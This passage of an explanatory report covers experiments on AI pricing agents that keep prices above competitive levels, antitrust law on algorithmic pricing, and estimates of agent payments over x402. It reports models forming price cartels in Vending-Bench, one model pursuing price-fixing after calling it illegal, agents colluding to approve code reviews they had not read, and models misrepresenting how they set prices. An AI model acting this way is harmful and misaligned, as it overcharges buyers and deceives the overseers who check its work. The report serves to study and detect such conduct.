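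Keppo and colleagues also compared the prices of three, four and five sellers with $1.47, which is the competitive price only when there are two sellers. Garra's derivation for this market gives the competitive price as 1 + 0.25/(1 − *s*), where *s* is one seller's share of all potential customers. That share shrinks as sellers join, so the competitive price falls. The last two columns include this correction.

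| Patient sellers | Average price | Reported increase over $1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Increase over that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

Three sellers charged what a monopolist owning all three products would charge. Prices fell sharply with a fourth and fifth seller, but five sellers still charged well above the competitive level after 1,000 periods. The figure for five sellers is the lowest of their prices in the last period, so their average was higher. Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion failed with five sellers because their prices never stayed within 5 percent of one another for 100 periods. It seems more accurate to say that the sellers failed to find a common price but still overcharged. By the simple formula above, a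 discount factor of 0.95 is enough to sustain collusion among 20 sellers, so the five probably had trouble coordinating rather than too little patience.

Differences between two agents also lowered prices. A patient agent paired with one that cared only about the current period ended 10 percent above the competitive price. When one of two patient agents couldn't see its rival's prices, the increase was 7 percent. This may be because collusion is harder to sustain when price cuts can go unnoticed. In the researchers' model, if a rival notices a cut only one time in four, the factor that the two translators need rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

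When a language model faced a Q-learning program, prices never settled. They ended 2 percent above the competitive level if the program had stopped learning and 8 percent above if it was still learning. The language model kept its price steady to invite cooperation, but the program didn't respond. A difference in size between two language models had little effect on the final price. DeepSeek-R1 32B and a version less than half as large took more than twice as long to settle as two agents of equal size, but their prices still reached 21 percent above the competitive level.

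GPT-5-mini gave more extreme results in five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged $2.31, or 57 percent above the competitive price of $1.47, and still charged 42 percent above it when one couldn't see the other's prices. Variety may therefore protect buyers less when the models are more capable. But $2.31 is far above the monopoly price, and the market's demand formula implies that two sellers charging it earn only about 7 percent more than they would at the competitive price. When instructed to consider only the current period, the same model charged about $1.05, although either seller could have more than tripled its profit immediately by charging $1.33. GPT-5-mini seems to have priced too high in one case and too low in the other, so skillful collusion may not explain the whole 57 percent.

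### What the agent sees

Bichler and colleagues used a harsher market, in which the goods were identical and the cheapest seller got every customer. In one setup, each agent saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every period. In the other, each agent saw only a summary of its own results. Every 25 or 50 periods, it assigned probabilities to a list of prices, and software used those probabilities to draw the actual prices. Buyers kept 15 percent of the surplus when both sellers used the first setup and 95 percent when both used the second.

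The researchers then returned to the market used by Fish and colleagues and changed one feature at a time, with five runs for each change. Having the agent give probabilities instead of a price made no difference. Hiding the rival's prices, or replacing the full history with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the competitive price. Doing both lowered prices further.

Hiding prices does less to keep prices down when the two sellers use different setups. In one run, an agent with the full history kept charging the highest price allowed, while an agent with a summary sometimes undercut it by one step and earned 66 percent of the profit. In another run, the second agent couldn't see its rival's prices but learned from its own sales that customers would pay high prices. The average price was lower than in the first run but still more than twice the competitive level.

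### Warnings, damages and newcomers

Garra tested three remedies on DeepSeek-V3.1, using the market and prompts of Fish and colleagues. Each remedy was run seven times with each prompt. The table shows the results for the prompt that warned against undermining profitability. On the index, 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
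|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone monitors the market | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The expected damages were deducted from each agent's profit and grew with the size and duration of its overcharging. Garra didn't tell the agents about the deduction, so they could respond only to lower profits. A real regulator would need to know costs and demand to calculate it. The third seller charged random prices around $1.47, which pushed the other two below the competitive price for the larger market. Seven runs are too few to be sure that damages work better than a warning.

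Directly instructing agents not to collude can work much better than warning them about monitoring. When Keppo and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini this instruction, two patient agents charged about $1.04, barely above cost. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include the instruction, and outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

Replacing an agent may not be enough to end collusion. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, tested this outside a market, with pairs of agents that checked each other's code. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading a complete log. The log was always too long to send, but a reward gave the agents a reason to approve the work anyway. Once both agents in a pair had broken this rule twice, Cahyono replaced one of them with a fresh agent.

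While the reward continued, collusion resumed with a newcomer within five rounds in 15 of 30 runs using GPT-6-Luna and 13 of 15 using Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Pairs of new agents began colluding that quickly in only 2 of 15 and 4 of 15 runs, respectively. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, both kinds of pair colluded in every run. When the reward stopped, the newcomer never colluded, and erasing both agents' memories ended collusion in every case.

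A pricing agent that remembers a profitable truce might draw a new rival into it, because high prices bring a continuing reward. However, Cahyono's trial of a pricing market gave no usable result, and collusion between Q-learning programs tends to collapse when one of them meets an unfamiliar rival.

### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents that can write to one another can agree on prices openly. In Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the startup Andon Labs, language models run competing vending machines for a simulated year, each trying to finish with the most money. They can exchange emails, goods and money. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a later model that still joined cartels, but less often.

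The next model reversed that improvement. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed with Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* adds that the model had called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" before pursuing it as "market stabilization."

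Agents that agree to collude don't always keep the agreement. In a July round, three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch, as quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 and then immediately charged $2.14. It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to attract their customers. Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. Buyers don't necessarily benefit when an agent breaks a pricing agreement, since $2.14 is still 43 percent above cost.

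These models may behave differently when real customers could suffer. In a talk described by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson said that some agents had considered the fact that they were in a simulation when making business decisions. But Andon Labs isn't the only group to see models collude when they can communicate. In the auctions in *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, three sellers and three buyers had a message channel, and all the models tested used it to agree on minimum prices.

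### Why some agents collude and others ruin each other

Whether pricing agents collude or fall into a price war depends partly on how much a seller gains by undercutting the others. In Agent Bazaar's price war, the goods were identical, and an undercut seller could go bankrupt before it had time to benefit from a truce. In the market that Fish and colleagues used, an undercut seller still made some sales, and nobody could go bankrupt.

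Bichler and colleagues' agents kept prices high even when they sold identical goods, provided they could see the full price history. An agent can learn from that history that its rival retaliates against price cuts, whereas an agent that sees only a summary of its own results is more likely to conclude that it can't sell at high prices.

Instructions can also affect whether agents collude. Without any remedy, Garra's agents scored 0.57 on the index with the prompt that warned against undermining profitability and −0.17 with the one that mentioned the benefit of lower prices. A long time horizon gives an agent a reason not to undercut its rival, but only if the rival also values future profits. The choice of model matters too, as it did in Agent Bazaar.

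The effect of adding sellers is less certain. Keppo and colleagues found lower prices with four or five sellers. But in single runs by Bichler and colleagues, four agents with full histories settled at the highest allowed price, while a group of three kept undercutting one another. Nobody has varied all these factors in one market, so it isn't known which matters most.

### What simulated duopolies leave out

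In a typical experiment, two sellers compete hundreds of times while costs and demand stay the same. No new competitors enter when prices are high unless the researcher adds them, and no large customer can demand a discount. Real sellers, such as translators, also differ in quality and often quote privately, so a rival may not know whether it lost a job because of price. The experiments show that language models can keep prices high without instructions to collude, but they don't show how often this happens in real markets.

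A 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, cited by Keppo and colleagues, found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This fits the experiments in which mismatched agents failed to collude. But the stations used older software, and petrol is unusually well suited to tacit collusion because it is standardized, local and sold at posted prices.

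### Why the law looks for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement, and similar prices alone don't prove one. This is because a law against matching a competitor's high price would be hard to obey. A translator whose only rival charges $40 can't ignore that price, and a court that objected to the translator matching it would have to decide what the translator should charge instead. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains how learning algorithms can raise prices without a secret deal, which makes this approach less effective.

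If real companies' agents had made Sol's proposal of a $2.15 minimum, it would be strong evidence of an agreement, and that agreement would be illegal even if an agent later broke it. The agents in Fish and colleagues' study would leave no such evidence.

Many recent US cases concern competitors that use the same pricing software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars*, hotel guests accused Atlantic City casino hotels of colluding through a program called Rainmaker. The guests allege that the hotels gave Rainmaker private data on rates and occupancy and followed its recommendations 90 percent of the time, according to *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷* (何, 2026). On July 29, 2026, a federal appeals court found the claims plausible, though this doesn't establish that the hotels colluded. The court also noted that using an algorithm isn't in itself anticompetitive.

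The Justice Department has taken a similar approach to RealPage, whose software recommends rents, in a settlement that targets the use of competitors' private data. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports a proposed settlement with another large landlord and a court decision that lets several states pursue RealPage and three landlords. A department official also advised companies to know what data enter their pricing tools and where the results go. PYMNTS's *McDonald’s Lawsuit Joins Widespread Legal Challenges to AI Pricing Algorithms* (2026) describes a related dispute in fast food, a federal antitrust suit against McDonald's in October.

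*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* notes that some states have gone further, particularly where competitors use an algorithm jointly. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that rely on competitors' data. It bans using such a tool as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices. It also makes cases easier to bring, because the complaint no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent decisions. New York has banned software that coordinates rents among landlords.

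These laws make shared pricing software riskier to use, but they don't clearly cover two translators whose separate agents each learn that cutting prices below $40 starts a price war. If both agents run on the same commercial language model, a court might have to decide whether that model counts as a shared pricing tool. California's law would still require a conspiracy or coercion.

### How an investigator could test an agent

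Reading an agent's explanations isn't enough to detect collusion. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model openly reported its intention to cooperate but misrepresented how it set its prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately also kept prices above the competitive level. A search for suspicious phrases could therefore miss both models.

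Price records alone can also mislead. Garra measured how much an agent raised its price after its rival raised its own by a dollar. The increase was about 8 cents with the prompt that produced high prices and 17 cents with the one that produced low prices. Ordinary competitors also follow each other's prices, so following isn't proof of collusion.

An investigator can learn more by running a copy of the agent in a simulated market. Once the agent's price has settled, a scripted rival can briefly cut its own price and then restore it. If the agent responds by going below its own most profitable price for that period, then gradually raises its price again, it is behaving as if it were punishing the cut. An agent that ignores the cut and loses customers may just be bad at setting prices. The investigator can then repeat the test with the rival's prices hidden, or with worries about a price war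 added to the agent's notes, as Fish and colleagues did.

The copy must match the system the seller used, because the same model can compete in one setup and overcharge in another. Bichler and colleagues recommend that sellers keep records of the model version, prompt, market data, memory, recommended prices and any human changes. They also recommend testing against different rivals and in different markets. For a translation agent, that would include testing against a rival that quotes privately, since an agent that keeps its price at $40 when everyone can see the quotes may cut it when quotes are private.

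## How much agents trade now, and who stands between them

Price wars and collusion between agents matter more if agents already trade a lot, but published figures for how much they trade vary widely. Levine, in *The honest number behind AI agent payments*, compares three figures for the same 30 days. Bloomberg reported $24 million, citing x402's own website. The data company Allium found about $3 million on blockchains. An analyst at Artemis Analytics then removed payments that wallets had made to themselves or passed around in circles, which left $1.6 million. Levine considers $1.6 million the honest figure, despite being a crypto investor with some reason to prefer the largest.

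Before relying on such a number, a reader should know which transfers it includes, whether it covers one month or everything since the start, whether the buyer and seller are separate parties, and whether the buyer is an agent.

The total can change by a factor of hundreds depending on which transfers are counted. Bitquery, another data company, counted $2.59 billion in August 2026. It included any payment that someone else had submitted to the blockchain for the payer, a method as useful to a trading venue taking deposits as to an agent buying a lookup. The Arbitrum blockchain carried 90 percent of the money but only 1.9 percent of the payments. Its average payment was about $6,700, which seems too large for software buying exchange rates.

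A count can also miss purchases. Dune's *Agentic payments* dataset has one row for each settlement on a blockchain, so it doesn't show every purchase when an agent uses the Machine Payments Protocol to set money aside once and draw on it for a thousand lookups. It also leaves out card payments made through the protocol.

### 136.7 million settlements

The most detailed count is in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026), which has the same lead author as *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*. It covers 280 days of x402 payments on the Base blockchain, from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026.

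Transfers on Base are not labeled as x402 payments, because the web request that makes a transfer an x402 payment happens outside Base. The researchers therefore counted a transfer as one only if it had the trace of a signed USDC authorization and was submitted by one of 30 known facilitators. The table shows why they needed both criteria.

| What counts as an x402 payment | Total value over 280 days |
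|---|---|
| Any USDC transfer from an address that ever submitted a signed authorization | $42.3 billion |
| Any signed authorization | $772 million |
| A signed authorization submitted by a known facilitator | $44.1 million |

The last rule gives 136,708,672 settlements. To find out how many were sales between separate parties, the researchers traced the source of the payers' money. They linked wallets that shared a funder, but only if that funder dealt almost exclusively with one operator's wallets, so that customers of a large exchange would not all be treated as one party. They also linked batches of addresses with the same improbable ending. They then sorted the settlements into three groups.

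| Group | What the blockchain shows | Share of settlements | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or the money never left a closed group of wallets | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Internal | Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, although some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed | The money reached someone outside any group the researchers could identify | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

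Three wallets made nearly all of the fictitious settlements. In November 2025 they paid themselves 27 million times, and all three stopped within the same two seconds. In the largest internal group, a funder gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each, and the wallets made 31.6 million payments to an address advertised by a service called lnpay. Of the $415,765 the address received, 98 percent went back to the funder.

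Ling and colleagues don't accuse lnpay or anyone else of faking trade. A company that holds wallets for its customers might fund them all from one account, so real customers could be behind the payments. But the payments would then be the company's bookkeeping, and it would still be a mistake to count them as independent purchases. Some groups are linked only by a shared funder, which is weaker evidence than the other links. If all of those groups are really made up of separate parties, the fictitious and internal share of settlements drops from 85 to 72 percent.

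### Why the bounds are so far apart

Only the fictitious payments are certain not to be trade. Subtracting them from the total leaves $20.3 million, the upper bound on independent trade. For the lower bound, the researchers counted only unattributed payments to services listed in Bazaar, Coinbase's catalog, which totaled $187,861, less than 1% of the upper bound.

Two large sums separate these figures. One is the $7.4 million of internal payments, which may or may not involve customers. The other is about $12.6 million that went to recipients outside the catalog, some of which may be private services that never advertised and others ordinary wallets that sold nothing. A blockchain records that money moved but not whether the payer received anything in return, so further study of the same records can't close the gap.

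Even the lower bound may be too high, because a seller could buy from itself through wallets with no visible connection, and Ling and colleagues would count the payments as reaching an independent service. They also trained a model on wallets that seven people had judged, and it classed 88 percent of the unattributed payers as behaving like manufactured traffic. They acknowledge that the judges may have mistaken automated traffic for fake traffic, so this figure is weak evidence of how much of the $12.8 million is real.

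For scale, eBay's sales of nearly $80 billion a year are about $9 million an hour. The upper bound for 280 days of x402 trade on Base equals a little over two hours of eBay's sales, and the lower bound equals about 74 seconds.

### A count that costs almost nothing to produce

The facilitator pays the blockchain's fee for each settlement, about a quarter of a cent. At that rate, repeating all 136.7 million settlements would cost about $356,000. Fees vary with how busy the network is, so the researchers give a range of $96,000 to $554,000. As long as facilitators cover the fee, an operator that orders the payments needs only some money to send around, and gets nearly all of it back. The lnpay group's 31.6 million payments used up $6,917, or one cent for every 46 payments.

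Operators may have a reason to go to this small trouble, because public indexes rank services by their number of transactions and promoters of some crypto tokens cite the same number. The daily count had its largest sustained fall when Coinbase began to charge for each settlement on January 1, 2026. Several groups of wallets also shut down that month, so the charge may not explain the whole fall.

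The change in settlements over time doesn't look like a growing market either. The first surge, in October 2025, followed the launch of PING, a token that people could create only by paying through x402. crypto.news' *Coinbase’s x402 has processed over 100 million transactions on Base* reports that the analytics company Chainalysis also attributes much of the early activity to PING. November and December accounted for 78 percent of the settlements in the study, while the number of paying wallets fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December. From January to June, settlements averaged about 145,500 a day.

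### From 25,163 listings to 249 sellers

Listings are as easy to inflate as payments. Ling and colleagues checked Bazaar in June 2026 and found 25,163 listings that accepted payment on Base, but all the payments would go to just 811 recipients. Of these recipients, 624 had received at least one payment, and 249 had earned $10 or more in total. Median earnings among the 624 were $3.96.

Two recipients accounted for 77 percent of the listings and together had earned about $2,234. Their listings were apparently generated from templates. The researchers sent one request to each of the 910 web hosts in the catalog, and 474 returned a price. Some of the others may have worked with a different request. Even so, an agent that treats each listing as a separate competitor will greatly overestimate how many sellers it can choose from.

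### What TRM Labs and Chainalysis found

Two reports from the autumn of 2026 on much of the same activity seem to contradict each other. TRM Labs, a company that traces blockchain payments, concluded in September that most x402 volume doesn't come from agents. In October, Chainalysis said agents' spending was growing fast, and its head of research told Fortune that the trend was "likely to be exponential."

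| Report | Coverage | Total | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million settlements, $44.1 million | Independent trade was between $187,861 and $20.3 million |
| TRM Labs | Base, Solana and Polygon, from May 2025 | 198.9 million settlements, $52.7 million | Agents made between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million that looks like commerce |
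| Chainalysis | Base, mid-2025 to the third quarter of 2026 | Over 138 million payments | Developers increasingly give agents budgets for everyday work |

The totals agree more closely than the conclusions drawn from them. Ling and colleagues also made a cruder count on the Solana blockchain, and adding it to their figures for Base gives about 186 million settlements worth $53 million.

*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, TRM Labs, 2026) first removed wallets that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million. These screens don't check who funded the buyers, so a group like lnpay's 337 wallets could pass all of them. They may also remove an honest seller that has just opened.

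Hodge then tried to separate agents from ordinary scripts with two tests. The looser test counted payers whose payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. The stricter one also required activity over several months, and either payments to more than one seller or an entry in an ERC-8004 registry. Payers who passed the looser test have paid about $1.9 million since May 2025, and those who passed the stricter one have paid about $154,000.

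The translation firm's agent would fail even the looser test, because its average payment is too large if it buys translations at $30 each, and its payments don't vary if it buys only exchange rates at $0.001 each. Hodge concedes that the test may miss agents with a single purpose. Ling and colleagues go further and reject this kind of evidence, because an agent using a fixed-price service would also make identical tiny payments. Their argument is stronger, and Hodge's range seems more useful as a count of agents that shop around than of all agents that buy.

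Genuine payments are not necessarily very autonomous. In Ling and colleagues' data, payers of advertised services outside the linked groups mostly had busy and quiet hours each day, while the fictitious and internal payers were almost equally active day and night. Much of the more credible demand may therefore come from software that works when people give it tasks.

Chainalysis's *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) measures how long new wallets held money before spending any of it. The median wait was 73 days in late 2025, but only 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. About 90 percent of the active wallets that qualified for the comparison received another deposit within 30 days, up from roughly 71 percent the year before. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that developers now fund continuing work rather than experiments.

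Chainalysis's reading may be right, but an operator circulating its own money would leave the same signs. Ling and colleagues found that wallets in fictitious and internal groups were the least likely to be active for only one day. In one group, the funder got its money back 16 seconds after sending it. The faster spending would support Chainalysis's reading only if it remained after such groups were removed. A cumulative total also can't show exponential growth by itself, because it never falls, even when trade does.

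Other totals vary widely with the method used. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402's volume since May 2025 at about $15.0 million after adjustments. The blockchain security company OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a report by the trading firm Keyrock that found more than $73 million in agent payments between May 2025 and April 2026.

### Cards and ordinary shops

These totals exclude purchases that agents make with their principals' cards. Card records are private, and an agent's order can look like any other, so outsiders can't count these purchases as they count settlements on Base. Agents' card purchases could total much more than x402's payments. If agents made one-thousandth of the purchases on eBay by value, they would spend almost $80 million a year there.

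The best evidence that agents use cards and ordinary shops is indirect. Visa and Mastercard have built ways for agents to identify themselves or pay, and eBay has barred agents that place orders without permission. Visa expects consumer-sized purchases to stay on cards and thinks existing payment systems have trouble with payments well under a dollar. This view suits Visa's business, but the way card fees are calculated supports it.

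Even the sellers that x402's supporters cite take cards. Levine names Firecrawl, which charges a cent to collect data from a web page, Browserbase, which rents out browser sessions, and the image service Freepik. An agent can use x402 to try one of these services once without a subscription. A firm whose agent uses the service every day might well subscribe by card, and the agent's purchases would then no longer appear on the blockchain.

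People also use AI to research purchases they make themselves. In a survey of 394 customers of Link, the payment company Stripe's digital wallet, half had used AI for shopping research at least monthly, according to Stripe's *What Link data tells us about AI spending*. The tenth of Link customers who spent most on AI products raised that spending from $183 a month in December 2025 to $359 in March 2026, but these amounts don't measure purchases AI made for them.

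### Who does the intermediary's jobs now

An agent that pays through x402 doesn't need eBay or a card network, but it still relies on several companies.

| Job | On x402 | In ordinary shops |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Coinbase's Bazaar and other catalogs | Marketplaces such as eBay, and assistants such as ChatGPT |
| Payment | Facilitators, mainly Coinbase, PayAI and Dexter, with Circle issuing the money | Visa, Mastercard, the banks, and processors such as Stripe |
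| Identity | Usually only a key, sometimes with an entry that the owner wrote in a public registry | Banks check the customer, and Visa's protocol helps shops recognize the agent |
| Disputes | The seller, or an escrow service if both sides chose one | The shop or marketplace, then the bank under the card network's rules |

Coinbase submitted 63.5 percent of the settlements on Base, and PayAI another 17 percent. On Solana, Dexter submitted 67.7 percent and PayAI 29 percent. These shares include fictitious and internal payments, so they don't show who handles most of the genuine trade.

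A facilitator has less power than eBay, because it can't alter a payment and sellers can do without it. But its role is growing: Galaxy, a crypto investment company, describes changes to x402 that let facilitators index services and their prices automatically. Facilitators could then influence which sellers agents find, as well as submit the payments.

Coinbase created x402, runs the best-known catalog, is the largest facilitator on Base, and helped start Base. It has given up some control over the protocol to a foundation, which opened under the Linux Foundation in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. Visa and Mastercard therefore help govern x402, although x402 payments don't have to go through either company.

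Circle, which issues USDC, has an even larger share of x402 payments than the facilitators do. Hodge found that 99.6 percent of x402's value settled in USDC, and Circle can block an address from using it. A trader that avoids every marketplace and card network still depends on Circle's policies.

New intermediaries have also appeared. Merit Systems sells data from Apollo, Google Maps, Whitepages and others through a single x402 service, mostly to agents that look for sales leads. Dealing with one reseller is less work for an agent than finding, testing and paying five suppliers directly. In Hodge's data, most payments in the first half of 2026 went through a single payment contract, and by the middle of the year AI services were receiving agents' payments through a router that forwards them.

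The weakest entries in the table are identity and disputes. Hodge points out that most owners don't use the public registries, that nobody verifies the claims of those who do, and that no person reviews a payment before it goes through. Open systems have made it cheap to pay a stranger, but not much easier to identify the stranger or recover the money.

### Open markets, platforms and designed economies

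Some economists hope that agents will weaken the platforms that stand between buyers and sellers. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues, 2025) describes assistant agents that work for consumers and service agents that work for businesses. Language models let the two talk without a script, but whom they may deal with depends on who controls the market. In an open web of agents, the firm's agent could approach any translator, while in a walled garden, the company that runs the market would decide which translators it could reach. Rothschild and colleagues argue that the choice between an open web and walled gardens will largely determine how widely AI spreads economic opportunity.

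Open markets appeal to a new translator that can't afford a prominent position on a platform, and to a buyer who wants to compare platforms. But a company that controls entry can keep out cheats, and it risks its reputation if it doesn't. The record so far gives some support to the platforms. Bazaar and ERC-8004 let almost anyone in, and much of what appeared there was template listings and false ratings. But eBay's rule against unapproved ordering agents also excludes honest ones, including any that would check whether the same item is cheaper elsewhere.

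Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) start *The Coasean Singularity?* with transaction costs, which Coase used to explain why firms exist. Agents make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts, so work that now happens inside a firm or on a platform could move to direct trades. The paper doesn't predict that intermediaries will vanish, and it leaves open whether people would gain overall, because easy messaging can cause congestion and sellers can use agents to make prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to make more elaborate markets practical. Deferred acceptance, for example, needs everyone's rankings, which agents could supply with little effort. Somebody still has to run the procedure, so new intermediaries could appear even if agents displace some existing ones.

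The argument from falling costs is strongest for tasks that software does well, such as sending payments. Sending $30 through x402 costs a fraction of a cent, but having a lawyer check one translation in ten adds an average of $6 to each job. That is more than the $5.50 eBay would take from a $40 sale at its average rate, and eBay's fee wouldn't cover checking the German. Cheaper payment changes little for the translation firm as long as judging the work is the expensive part.

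In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by whether people design them deliberately or they arise by accident, and by how easily money and shocks pass between them and the human economy. They expect the present course to lead to an accidental economy with few barriers between it and the human one, and would prefer a designed economy with controlled connections. They propose, among other things, giving every user's agent the same amount of a special currency to bid with, so that rich users' agents couldn't simply outbid the rest.

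Such a currency would need someone to issue it, decide who counts as a user and stop people from selling their share for dollars. That issuer would be a more powerful intermediary than eBay, and agents that disliked its rules could trade in USDC instead. The small amount of genuine trade makes a crash among today's x402 agents less worrying, but it also makes new rules easier to introduce, because few businesses depend on the old ones yet.

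Even buyers who trust the technology may want an intermediary who can return their money, and who will still exist and have funds when the seller has gone. Sellers sometimes want one too, since buyers will pay more to a stranger if a third party backs the sale. But everyone pays for the protection, including those who never need it, and the intermediary can decide a dispute wrongly. The eBay seller who lost both her item and the payment believed this had happened to her.

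x402's record can't settle whether buyers would give up that protection. According to Grigera Naón, more than 87 percent of the payments that Chainalysis counted were for less than 10 cents, and hardly anyone would file a claim over 10 cents. The better test will be what agents' principals choose for purchases of $30 or $300, when they can pay a stranger directly at a discount or pay more for a refund if the work is bad.
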